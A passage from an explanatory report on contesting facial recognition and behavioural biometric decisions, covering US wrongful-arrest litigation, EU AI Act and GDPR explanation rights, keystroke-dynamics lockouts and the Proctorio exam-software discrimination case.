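The prosecutor later told the defence about the search, so Tolbert could challenge the warrant. The trial judge called the identification "admittedly unreliable" and barred the prosecution from using the evidence. The judge relied partly on Clearview's ban on using results in "any court filing", and held that a warrant application is one, which the prosecution disputes. The ACLU considers this a side issue and argues that the detective's wording was enough to invalidate the warrant, because it presented a possibility as a fact. It cites a Pennsylvania case in which a witness told police that a man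 in a photograph looked "an awful lot like" someone who had thrown a punch. The officer wrote that the witness had "recognized" the man, and a federal court found this misleading.

The prosecution also argues that the sentence about the identification made no difference. Police had seen the suspect use the front door of the same building six days after the killing, and prosecutors say this door leads only to Tolbert's apartment. The ACLU replies that the building has several apartments and that Legg didn't mention where the door led, so the judge couldn't have considered it.

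A complete affidavit might have given probable cause. If police had traced the suspect to the building without using the match, Tolbert's address would be strong corroboration, because a chance lookalike from Clearview's billions of pictures is very unlikely to live there. But if police had watched the building because Tolbert lived there, they may simply have seen Tolbert, whom the software had selected for his resemblance to the suspect. So the judge needed to know whether police linked the suspect to the building before or after the software matched him to Tolbert.

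Whether a better affidavit could have saved the warrant depends on Legg's state of mind. In *State v. Castagnola* (2015), the Ohio Supreme Court considered officers who present their own inference as fact and so take over the judge's role. If the inference was significant and the officer acted intentionally or with conscious indifference, the warrant is invalid, even if a full account would have shown probable cause. If the officer was only negligent, the court replaces the inference with the underlying facts and reconsiders whether they establish probable cause.

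The ACLU filed its brief in April 2026, while the prosecution's appeal was before Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals. In June, Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) reported that defence lawyers and advocacy groups hoped the ruling would make police disclose more about their use of AI.

Suppressing evidence does little for an innocent person, because police have usually found nothing to suppress. An unlawful arrest doesn't normally prevent a prosecution either. Robert Dillon, who was innocent, could have used a *Franks* challenge to attack the warrant, but the same argument would mainly have helped him in a lawsuit, once he no longer faced the charge.

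### When a witness confirms the match

Police arrested Porcha Woodruff at home for a carjacking in February 2023, while she was eight months pregnant and getting children ready for school. She spent ten hours in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Woodruff sued LaShauntia Oliver, the Detroit detective who had prepared the warrant request. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge, Judith Levy, found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit. Levy also wrote that facial recognition searches "may be fundamentally unreliable".

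Unlike Kilmer, Oliver had a witness, the carjacking victim, who had picked Woodruff's photograph from a lineup. Courts normally let police rely on a victim's identification unless the police have reason to doubt it, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The ACLU had argued in a brief to Levy that police do have reason to doubt an identification when the photograph came from a face search.

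If courts follow both rulings, an officer can reduce the risk of a lawsuit by adding a lineup, even one that provides little evidence. Dillon's case may test this. The investigator disclosed the match and had a witness, so Dillon's lawyers argue that the facts missing from the warrant application, such as the plate search, would have defeated probable cause. To win on this point, they must persuade a court that these facts outweigh the lineup and that the investigator omitted them at least recklessly.

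### An arrest without a warrant

Sometimes no judge reviews the match before the arrest. *Bodycam footage reveals moment innocent man is arrested after AI misidentifies him* recounts the claims in Jason Killinger's lawsuit. The facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, reported a "100% match" between Killinger and Michael Ellis, whom the casino had banned for sleeping there. Security staff rejected Killinger's driving licence and called the police. He says he was in custody for 11 hours, and that about four hours in handcuffs bruised him and hurt his shoulder.

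*Franks* doesn't help Killinger, because there was no affidavit. The question is whether the officer had probable cause at the casino, where he had to weigh the match against a licence in another name. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't apply to the casino's guards, because the casino is a private company, so claims against it have to rest mainly on other law.

A city can't claim qualified immunity, but it isn't automatically liable for what its officers do. The plaintiff has to trace the violation to the city's own policy or custom. Inadequate training can count if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk that its officers would violate people's rights. Reno's liability depends on this issue, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026). The training would have to cover private security systems as well as police software.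 An officer who doesn't know what "100%" measures may take it for proof that a licence is fake.

### Good faith

Officers can also argue that they acted in good faith because a judge approved the warrant. In criminal cases, courts generally admit evidence if police reasonably relied on a warrant that was later found invalid. In lawsuits, a judge's approval is strong evidence that the officer behaved reasonably. But neither argument works well for an officer who misled the judge, because the approval was then based on false or incomplete information.

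Some officers may mislead a judge without meaning to. *Police Department Policy*, a facial recognition policy reposted online, defines "identification" as a positive search result, which "alone does not constitute probable cause for arrest". An officer using this definition could honestly write that he had an identification, and the judge would probably think that a person had recognised the suspect. Legg would find it harder to argue that he misled the judge unintentionally, because he had received the warning printed on the results.

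An officer may also repeat somebody else's misleading statement. The Supreme Court wrote in *Franks* that police can't avoid the rule by passing a deliberate falsehood through a colleague who doesn't know it is false. That could matter in a case like Randal Reid's, where a second detective relied on the first one's identification. But *Franks* doesn't cover falsehoods by private informants. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator told two police forces that somebody had "recognized" her. Officers who believed this might have a good defence, unless they had reason to ask who had recognised her and how.

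### Rules on what counts as corroboration

A court that reviews a warrant decides only whether the officer had enough evidence in that case. Some police forces and legislatures have tried to set a standard in advance. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, counts seven states that forbid arrests based solely on a face recognition match. Such a rule would have covered Osorio's case, but an officer can satisfy it by adding a lineup.

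Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams bans warrants based only on a facial recognition match and a lineup. It also requires police to have independent and reliable evidence linking a matched person to the crime before they put that person in a lineup. The city agreed to train officers on the risks of facial recognition, including higher error rates for people of colour, and to review cases since 2017 in which police used it to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. Insurance Journal reports that Woodruff's arrest also contributed to Detroit's changes, although she lost her own case.

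A settlement binds only the city that signed it, but Indiana has a similar rule in state law. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

The rules differ in which wrongful arrests they would probably have prevented:

| Rule | Osorio | Dillon |
|---|---|---|
| A match can't be the only basis for an arrest | Yes | No, police also had a lineup |
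| Police must tell the judge about the search | Probably, if they also disclosed the second man | No, the judge knew about the match |
| Police need independent evidence before a lineup | Not relevant, since the warrant didn't rest on a lineup | Yes, unless police had other evidence linking him to the crime |
| Police must tell the judge about evidence against the match | Yes, if they disclosed the visible differences | Probably |

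Fan (2025) proposes updating the probable cause standard for arrests that start with identifications from large databases. Fan also proposes notice to defendants before trial and expert witnesses who can explain to juries how such identifications fail.

### What a plaintiff must prove

A person who sues an officer over a warrant like Dillon's generally has to prove that:

- the officer made a false statement or left out a fact, knowingly or recklessly;
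- an accurate affidavit would not have given probable cause;
- the law was clear enough at the time to defeat qualified immunity.

An alibi can end a prosecution, but it doesn't prove the claims in a later lawsuit. Osorio's work records show that he was innocent, but the lawsuit is about what Kilmer knew and wrote. To prove that, the plaintiff needs the affidavit, the search results, the emails about them and the policy in force. Tolbert had this material because a prosecutor disclosed it in time. If prosecutors drop the charges early, the person charged may have to sue to get it.

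Even a successful claim comes too late to prevent the harm. Williams was arrested in January 2020 (Jones, 2026, *The Face of Criminality*) and waited more than four years for his settlement, which included $300,000.

| Person | Arrest | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | January 2020 | Settled in June 2024 |
| Porcha Woodruff | February 2023 | Dismissed in August 2025 |
| Jason Killinger | 2023 | City's liability still in dispute in October 2026 |
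| Robert Dillon | August 2024 | Filed in June 2026 |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | January 2025 | Allowed to continue in November 2026 |

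## What does EU law entitle a person to be told?

American rules on disclosure and warrants mostly help people who already have a court case. In the EU, people can also ask an organisation to explain a decision without one. Three laws matter most. The AI Act sets duties according to what an AI system is for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data that companies and most public bodies hold, and the Law Enforcement Directive covers data that police and prosecutors use to deal with crime.

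### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text of the Act's right to an explanation. Each of its conditions could exclude somebody:

- "Any affected person subject to a decision". The person need not have used the system or agreed to it. The right belongs to the individual, so a campaign group can't use it on its own account to examine a system.
- "Taken by the deployer". The person asks the organisation that used the system, not the company that made it. This leaves a gap when one police force runs the search and another makes the arrest, as in Francisco Arteaga's case. The force that searched didn't decide anything about him, and the force that arrested him could reply that it had never used the system. A court could close the gap by holding that a force that orders a search uses the system under its own authority, which is the Act's test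 for a deployer.
- "On the basis of the output". Recital 171, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, has a narrower phrase, "based mainly upon the output". A force could argue that it acted on a witness's choice and treated the match only as a lead. The person can answer that the search put their photograph in front of the witness.
- "High-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Annex III is a closed list of uses, from policing to recruitment. Article 86 covers all of them except critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.
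- "Legal effects or similarly significantly affects". An arrest has legal effects, but it is less clear whether a shop's refusal to let somebody in is serious enough. The person's own view counts on whether the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights was adverse.

A person who meets these conditions can ask the deployer to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". For a face match, the explanation of the system's role should cover whether the search produced the person's name or only confirmed it, which picture police searched with, what results the search returned, and who checked them. The main elements are the reasons for the decision, such as the match and the witness's choice.

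Evidence against the match may not count as an element of the decision, so a police force could answer an Article 86 request honestly without mentioning evidence like the licence plate search in Robert Dillon's case.

Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and doesn't oblige the deployer to reconsider the decision. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can make exceptions to the right, which will matter most for police. The right applies only as far as other EU law doesn't already grant it. *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), by Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, includes a model letter for making a request and is available on the Austrian social ministry's website.

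### Searches that count as remote, and those that don't

Point 1(a) of Annex III lists remote biometric identification and excludes systems whose sole purpose is verification. A traveller rejected by a passport gate, or a customer whose bank doesn't recognise her face, therefore can't rely on this point. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's reason, that verification is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights. The impact may be minor for most checks, but it isn't for a customer whose account stays locked.

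The Commission also excludes many one-to-many searches. Under the Act, identification is remote only if it happens without the person's active involvement. The Commission takes active involvement to mean consciously presenting oneself to a sensor, so a sign that warns people about the cameras isn't enough. Its examples lead to some surprising distinctions:

| Search | High-risk under point 1(a)? | Reason |
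|---|---|---|
| Police search with a still from a private camera to find a burglar | Yes | The person took no part |
| Police compare faces from a stadium's ceiling cameras with a database after an incident | Yes | The visitors took no part |
| A camera at the stadium entrance checks for banned visitors | No | Visitors step in front of it |
| Police photograph a suspect in custody and search a database with the picture | No | The suspect took part |
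| A passport gate also searches a criminal database | Yes | The gate does more than verify |
| Police group the faces in footage from one crime scene | No | They don't establish anyone's identity |

A fan whom software mistakes for a banned hooligan could therefore use Article 86 if the ceiling cameras made the match, but not if the entrance camera did, even if the club bans him in both cases. The custody example is harder to defend because a detainee can't walk away from the camera as a visitor can, and a false match could tie him to a crime he knows nothing about.

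Calling a match "only a lead" doesn't remove a police search from the Annex III list. A provider can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but the Commission writes that human involvement doesn't affect the classification. It also writes that a system does more than such a task if it scores or ranks data, or makes a specific recommendation about a case. A candidate list ranks data and makes a specific recommendation.

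According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Courts could disagree even with the final version.

### When a selfie check costs somebody their work

Suppose a delivery platform asks its couriers for a selfie before each shift and compares it with their profile photograph. The software rejects one courier's selfies twice, and the platform suspends his account. The selfie check is verification, so point 1(a) of Annex III doesn't apply, but point 4(b) covers AI systems intended to make decisions that affect the terms or termination of a working relationship.

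The courier can reasonably argue that his case belongs under the employment heading. The exclusion for verification applies only to the biometrics heading, and the check does more than confirm his identity if a failure suspends him automatically. The Commission's draft also treats several components as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so an exemption for one component doesn't exempt the whole system.

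The platform can reply that classification depends on the purpose the provider has defined, and that a company selling the same face check to banks, gyms and delivery platforms doesn't intend it for decisions about jobs. This reply is strongest if a manager decides on each suspension, and weakest if the platform built the software itself or set it to suspend people automatically. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties.

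Even without winning this argument, the courier may be able to rely on the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024. It requires platforms to explain decisions that automated systems take or support, and to give written reasons for suspending an account no later than the day the suspension takes effect. A human must make the decision to suspend. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has to reply in writing within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Where they have done so, the courier gets a deadline and a review, neither of which Article 86 offers.

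### What deployers must do without a request

People need to know that a system is being used on them before they can ask about it. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of Annex III systems that make, or help make, decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. According to Recital 93, the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the kind of decisions involved and the right to an explanation. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

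Police follow the information rules of the Law Enforcement Directive instead. They can meet many of these rules with general information on a website, and they can delay or leave out details that might obstruct an investigation. A general notice that a force uses facial recognition doesn't tell someone like Kimberlee Williams that her photograph came up in a search.

Article 14(5) requires providers to design remote identification systems so that nobody acts on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 allows one of them to be the system's operator. National law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which can arrest or deport people, from the two-person check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

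The second reviewer adds less when the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly accept a certain lookalike 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would accept him 9% of the time. But a lookalike who fools one trained person is likely to fool another, so the true figure lies between 9% and 30%, and it will be close to 30% if the second reviewer already knows what the first decided.

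Article 26(10) covers police searches of recordings, not live video. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of such a search. Like the American bans on arrests based only on a match, this rule would have protected Alain Vizcay Osorio, on his account, but probably not Dillon. The word "solely" leaves unclear whether police may rely on a match together with evidence that depends on it.

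The same paragraph requires police who run a targeted search for a suspect to get authorisation from a judge or from an authority whose decisions a court can review. They can request it up to 48 hours afterwards. But they need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A search like the one that produced Dillon's name, which used a picture of an unknown man from the scene, probably falls under this exception.

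### What applies now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties but didn't change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86 or of Annex III.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Two reviewers (Article 14(5)) | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice to affected people and workers (Article 26(7) and (11)) | 2 December 2027 |
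| Limits on police searches of recordings (Article 26(10)) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| High-risk rules, for other older systems | When their design changes significantly |

The regulation postponed parts of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the default date in *Article 113*, the Act's timetable. So people have had the right to an explanation for four months, but deployers don't have to tell them about the system for another year.

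A deployer that wants to refuse a request for an explanation today could argue that no high-risk system exists yet, because Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, doesn't apply to them until December 2027. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that lawmakers could easily have postponed Article 86 too.

The other argument is stronger. It rests on a new Article 111(2) in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Under this provision, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start in December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Operators include deployers, and every system in use today was on the market before then. Read literally, the provision leaves Article 86 without effect until December 2027, although that is hard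 to reconcile with the decision not to change Article 86's start date. Courts will have to choose between the two provisions.

The exemption for older systems could also last a long time. According to the regulation's recital 39, it depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a given type and model. A shopping centre that installs face recognition in 2029 could still be exempt if the provider first sold the model in 2026 and hasn't changed its design. Until courts settle these points, a person asking for an explanation does better to cite data protection law as well.

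### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR also covers passport gates, bank logins and the entrance camera at the stadium, because it doesn't depend on the AI Act's list. Under Article 15, people can ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. They can also ask who has received the data and, if the organisation didn't collect it from them, where it came from. The organisation must normally answer within a month, free of charge. In Maryland, information about the source could have shown Williams that an unknown person on an email list had supplied her name.

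In a false match, the reference photograph and its template are clearly the affected person's data, but the probe image shows somebody else, who has privacy rights too. The organisation has filed the probe image as a picture of the affected person and acted on that basis, so it is arguably both people's data. EU data protection authorities take a similar view of identity theft in their guidelines on access, where victims can see data that a fraudster generated in their name. An organisation could blur other people in the frame and show the rest.

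Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human look at the case, give their own view and contest the decision. If the decision is based on biometric data that identifies people, a contract is not enough, and the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

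Organisations can try to escape these rules by saying that someone else makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan because of SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA told the applicant that it only supplied information to its partners, who made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would deny deciding anything and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

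A company that runs a shared watchlist for shops is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If guards nearly always turn away the person an alert names, the alert itself could count as the decision, and the company would owe that person the explanation. If guards compare the pictures carefully and often overrule the software, Article 22 would not apply, but the person would still have the ordinary right to a copy of their data.

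In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result.

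For a rejected selfie, such an explanation might read: "Your score was 0.58, and we accept 0.60 or more. Photographs with the light behind you often score lower." This gives the customer recourse, a way to pass the check next time, but does little for someone wrongly matched to a watchlist. However, the court also tied the explanation to the right to contest the decision, which gives that person a reason to ask for the picture, the score and the threshold.

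Dun & Bradstreet had refused to explain more, citing trade secrets. The court held that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't automatically deny access because trade secrets are at stake. Unlike a defendant seeking source code in New Jersey, the customer doesn't first have to show why she needs the information.

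Regulation 2026/1744 doesn't amend the GDPR. It is part of a package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), and the changes to the GDPR are in a separate proposal. Under the Commission's text, a company could automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could have taken it. Organisations could also refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. If lawmakers adopt this, an organisation might refuse people who want their file to prepare a lawsuit, a use of the right that the Court of Justice has so far allowed.

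### What police may hold back

The Law Enforcement Directive entitles people to less information. Under Article 14, they can ask whether police hold data about them and request a copy, along with any available information about its origin. The article doesn't list the logic of an automated decision. Article 11 bans decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have adverse legal effects, unless a law authorises them and provides at least for human intervention.

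National laws can also restrict access, wholly or partly, for as long as this is necessary and proportionate to protect an investigation, public security or other people's rights. Police must normally give written reasons for a refusal, but can leave them out if giving them would harm one of these interests. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check the file on their behalf. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the person can challenge the outcome in court.

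These limits matter less once police have released someone and dropped the case. Police can still argue that the real culprit is at large, but this hardly justifies withholding the date of the crime from a person they have already questioned about it.

Directive 2012/13, on information in criminal proceedings, is more useful to somebody in custody. It requires authorities to give detained people or their lawyers the documents they need to challenge the lawfulness of the arrest. If an arrest rests on a face match, these should include the search result. The authorities must also give access to the material evidence for and against the accused, no later than when they submit the accusation to a court. This duty covers evidence like the plate search in Dillon's case, which Article 86 might not cover.

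### Reasons for the decision, or an explanation of the model?

On one reading of Article 86, the deployer must give the reasons for its decision and explain what part the AI played. Two things support this reading. The article doesn't use the phrase "logic involved", which lawmakers could have copied from the GDPR, and the duty falls on the deployer, which usually doesn't know how the model works.

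On the other reading, an explanation of the system's role is meaningful only if it also covers why the system gave that output. An officer who arrested a man because the software matched him has no other reason to offer. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points to the GDPR, under which an adviser to the Court of Justice wanted people to be told both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. AlgoSoc adds that Article 86 entered the Act with little discussion of its implications, so the drafting history may not settle the question.

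BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. Recital 171 supports this, since it calls for an explanation that people can use as a basis for exercising their rights. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) likewise advises companies that people often need the explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

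For a face match, giving the reasons for the decision serves this purpose better than a saliency map, which would look much the same for a true match and a lookalike. But if the law is read as requiring reasons, a deployer could classify the score, the threshold, the length of the candidate list and the error rate as details of the model and withhold them. A better reading treats them as elements of the decision whenever the decision relied on the match, because without them nobody can tell how much weight the match deserved.

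Deployers may not have these figures. Article 13 of the Act requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, including the system's accuracy, but this duty also starts in December 2027. Until then, whether a deployer gets this information depends on its contract with the provider.

### Two replies to the same request

Suppose that police in an EU country arrest a man called Keller for a theft from a pharmacy. His employer confirms that he was at work, and police release him and drop the case. He then asks for an explanation under Article 86 and for his data. A force could send him this:

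> We arrested you on suspicion of theft. During the investigation we used an AI system for biometric identification as a supporting tool. The system uses a neural network to compare facial features and suggest possible matches. Trained officers confirmed the result. The main elements of our decision were the biometric comparison and an identification by a witness. A human officer decided to arrest you.

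Or it could send this:

> On 4 March we searched 6 million police photographs with the enclosed picture from the pharmacy's camera, taken on 3 March at 18:42. The software always lists the ten most similar faces. Your 2019 photograph came third, with a score of 0.71. The others scored between 0.66 and 0.74. One officer chose you from the list, and a second officer, who knew of this choice, agreed. We then put your photograph in a lineup, and the pharmacist picked it. We had no evidence against you apart from the search and the pharmacist's choice, and we didn't check where you had been. If our records still name you as a suspect, Inspector Brandt, who had no part in the arrest, will correct them. You can write to her, and she will reply within 14 days.

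| Rule | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI system (Article 86) | "A supporting tool" | It produced his name, from a list of ten |
| Main elements of the decision (Article 86) | The match and the witness | The same, and how one led to the other |
| Basis for exercising his rights (recital 171) | Nothing he can check | A date, a time, a picture and a contact |
| His data and its origin (Law Enforcement Directive) | Missing | His photograph's year, rank and score, though he should also get a copy |
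| Two separate reviewers (Article 14(5)) | Seems satisfied | Doubtful, because the second knew the first one's choice |
| No arrest based solely on the match (Article 26(10)) | Seems satisfied | Doubtful, because the lineup depended on the search |

The first reply doesn't give Keller the data he requested, but a court that reads Article 86 literally might accept it as an explanation, because it states the AI system's role and lists the main elements of the decision in plain language. But the force could send the same reply, with only the offence changed, to anyone it arrests after a search and a lineup. It would fail the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling because it doesn't describe the procedure actually applied to Keller's data. That ruling interprets the GDPR, which doesn't bind police in criminal investigations, but a court could borrow its reasoning to decide what "meaningful"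 requires in the AI Act.

A lawyer who reads Article 86 as a right to an explanation of the model might object that the second reply doesn't describe how the network compares faces. But the scores do provide the kind of information the court in the Dun & Bradstreet case had in mind. They show that Keller would have dropped off the list with a score below 0.66, and that the software rated two other people as more similar to the thief.

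Parts of the second reply go beyond what the law clearly requires. Article 86 doesn't require police to admit what they failed to check or to name an officer who will answer within a fixed time, although the Law Enforcement Directive gives Keller a right to have wrong data corrected. Police might refuse to send Keller the picture because it shows another person, but they could still let him look at it in the station. That is often enough to see that the man at the counter has a different build or a tattoo.

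## What can be contested when a system judges behaviour?

If software locks a bank customer out because of how she typed her password, she has no picture to look at, unlike Keller. The record of her login is a list of times in milliseconds, and neither she nor the bank's complaints staff can tell from it who was typing.

### A profile or a norm

Some behavioural systems compare a person with a stored profile of their own habits, usually to check identity. Others compare the person with a norm, which may be what most people do or what a rule allows, and report anyone who departs from it.

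Gait recognition usually starts from video. Software extracts the walker's outline from each frame, and a neural network turns the series of outlines into a template, which the system compares with stored templates, much as in face recognition. A long coat, a heavy bag or a sore knee can change the score. Voice recognition also compares templates, computed from recordings, and a cold or a poor phone line can change the score.

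Systems that judge typing use times, so a person can follow the arithmetic by hand. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) gives the two classic measurements, which are how long a key is held down and the time between releasing one key and pressing the next. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (2026) lists four versions of the second measurement, depending on whether timing starts and stops at a press or a release.

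A system can also compare the same times with a norm. Some banks use software that looks for long pauses and hesitant typing, because customers taking instructions from a fraudster over the phone tend to type that way. Customers who are tired or looking for their glasses also tend to pause and hesitate.

### One login, key by key

Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, compared four ways of checking typing against a profile. The simplest takes each time in the login, finds how far it lies from the customer's average, divides that by how much the time usually varies for her, and adds up the results:

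score = sum of (distance from her average ÷ her usual variation)

In this invented example, the password is "sun" and the bank locks the account when the score is above 6. The table gives the times in milliseconds, with each time's contribution to the score in brackets.

| Measurement | Average | Usual variation | Ordinary day | New keyboard | Sprained finger | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
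| Holding s | 95 | 10 | 100 (0.5) | 110 (1.5) | 97 (0.2) | 80 (1.5) |
| Holding u | 90 | 10 | 85 (0.5) | 108 (1.8) | 115 (2.5) | 110 (2.0) |
| Holding n | 100 | 10 | 104 (0.4) | 115 (1.5) | 120 (2.0) | 85 (1.5) |
| From s to u | 120 | 20 | 130 (0.5) | 134 (0.7) | 170 (2.5) | 90 (1.5) |
| From u to n | 140 | 20 | 130 (0.5) | 156 (0.8) | 220 (4.0) | 170 (1.5) |
| **Score** | | | **2.4** | **6.3** | **11.2** | **8.0** |

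A new keyboard with stiffer keys pushes the customer's score just over the threshold. When she sprains her right index finger, which she uses to type both u and n, she scores 11.2, worse than a stranger who knows her password. Any threshold that let her in with the sprain would also let in this stranger.

### Profiles go out of date

Parkinson and colleagues used recordings of 85 people who typed 40 passwords four times each, once a week for eight weeks. With the method above, the error rate (with both kinds of error equally common) was 21.0% when the login came from the same week as the latest typing in the profile, and 33.1% when it came seven weeks later. The error rate of the most accurate method, a neural network, rose from 14.6% to 25.5%. Across the four methods, the error rate rose by about 1.7 percentage points per week.

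These rates are high partly because the test was hard. An earlier study got 9.6% with a similar method. But *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) describes typing as less permanent and generally less accurate than face or iris recognition. The methods that Parkinson and colleagues tested turned away between 80% and 95% of genuine users when thresholds were strict enough to let through only 1% of strangers. A bank would therefore have to combine typing with other signals.

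Someone contesting a lockout can therefore ask how old the profile was. The bank has the date, and a layperson can understand it. The profile's age may matter more than a change of computer, which may be the first excuse that comes to mind. In the fifth week of the study, a pandemic lockdown moved the participants from university computers to their own. This raised the probability of an error by only half a percentage point, less than a third of what one week's delay added. That is an average, and a new keyboard may affect some people far more than others. The researchers reset the threshold for each delay. A bank that didn't would probably reject more genuine customers as their profiles aged.

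Banks can keep a profile current by adding each accepted login to it. If they do, the profile used to lock the customer out may no longer exist when she complains, unless the bank saved a copy. If the system lets an intruder in, the intruder's typing becomes part of her profile, and her own typing matches it less closely from then on.

### What a breakdown by key can prove

An explanation of the lockout could list the contributions in the table: "The time from u to n was 80 milliseconds longer than usual and added 4.0 to your score of 11.2." This is more useful to the customer than a heat map over a nose, because she may know why the delay happened. She can also point out that measurements involving her right index finger account for 11.0 of the 11.2, while her left hand typed the s as usual. The stranger's differences, by contrast, are spread over every key. A doctor's note from before the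 login would give the bank good reason to believe her.

The breakdown of slow keys still doesn't show who typed, because an intruder might also have been slow on those keys. A customer who sees it may honestly blame a sore finger that had nothing to do with it, or invent an excuse to match. The bank would learn more if it asked the customer what had been different that day before showing the breakdown, then checked whether the answer fitted.

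She could also type the password again once her finger has healed. A score of 2.4 would show that the profile is hers and that something temporary had raised the earlier score, but not that she made the disputed login. To prove that, she needs evidence from outside the typing data, such as records showing that the login came from her own phone at her own address. Such evidence can overrule a system's result without showing that the system made an error.

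Only the simplest method allows such simple arithmetic. The network that did best in the study turns the whole login into a template, so a breakdown by key would have to be approximated, with the same uncertainty as a saliency map. A bank that wants exact explanations would have to accept a less accurate system, with an error rate of 21.0% instead of 14.6% in this study.

### When the result is "suspicious"

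A customer either made a login or didn't, even if nobody can prove which. When a system judges behaviour against a norm, there may be no such fact. Suppose exam software reports that a student looked away from the screen 14 times and marks this as suspicious. The recording can show whether she looked away, but nothing can settle whether doing so was suspicious, because the word describes how the software's designers saw the behaviour. She could accept the count and still contest the label by explaining that she thinks better when looking out of the window.

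A student flagged for unusual behaviour needs to contest the step from "unusual" to "cheated", but the relevant figures are rarely available. For example, if 20 of 1,000 students cheat in an exam, and the software flags 60% of the cheats and 10% of everyone else, it flags 12 cheats and 98 honest students, so about one flagged student in nine has cheated. Software that flags the most unusual 5% of students will do so even when nobody cheats, just as a face search without a threshold always returns a list of candidates. A university can avoid punishing people for being unusual by requiring evidence of the cheating itself, such as a phone visible on the recording or answers copied from another student.

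### Robin Pocornie and "face not found"

The best-known dispute over exam software concerned an earlier step, detecting that a student was there. Robin Pocornie was a master's student at VU Amsterdam in 2020–21, when the university held exams online with Proctorio, a program that checked for a face through the webcam and then monitored movements during the exam. Pocornie, who is Black, got messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark", and several times had to log in again mid-exam. She asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to find that the software had discriminated against her.

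The student had no effective way to examine the software. EU case law allows a person in that position to rely on general data, according to the Human Rights Board's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), a translated press release. Research showed that face detection works less well on darker skin, and both sides agreed that she had had some trouble with the software. In December 2022 the Board held that this was enough to presume discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to disprove it. The university had offered a non-public study commissioned by the supplier and login data that did not compare her properly with other students.

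In October 2023 the institute dropped the presumption after accepting new evidence that her trouble had other causes, quoted in Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* as "a poor internet connection or wearing glasses". The institute added that Proctorio might still discriminate in other situations. The ruling was non-binding (NL Times, *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color*, 2023).

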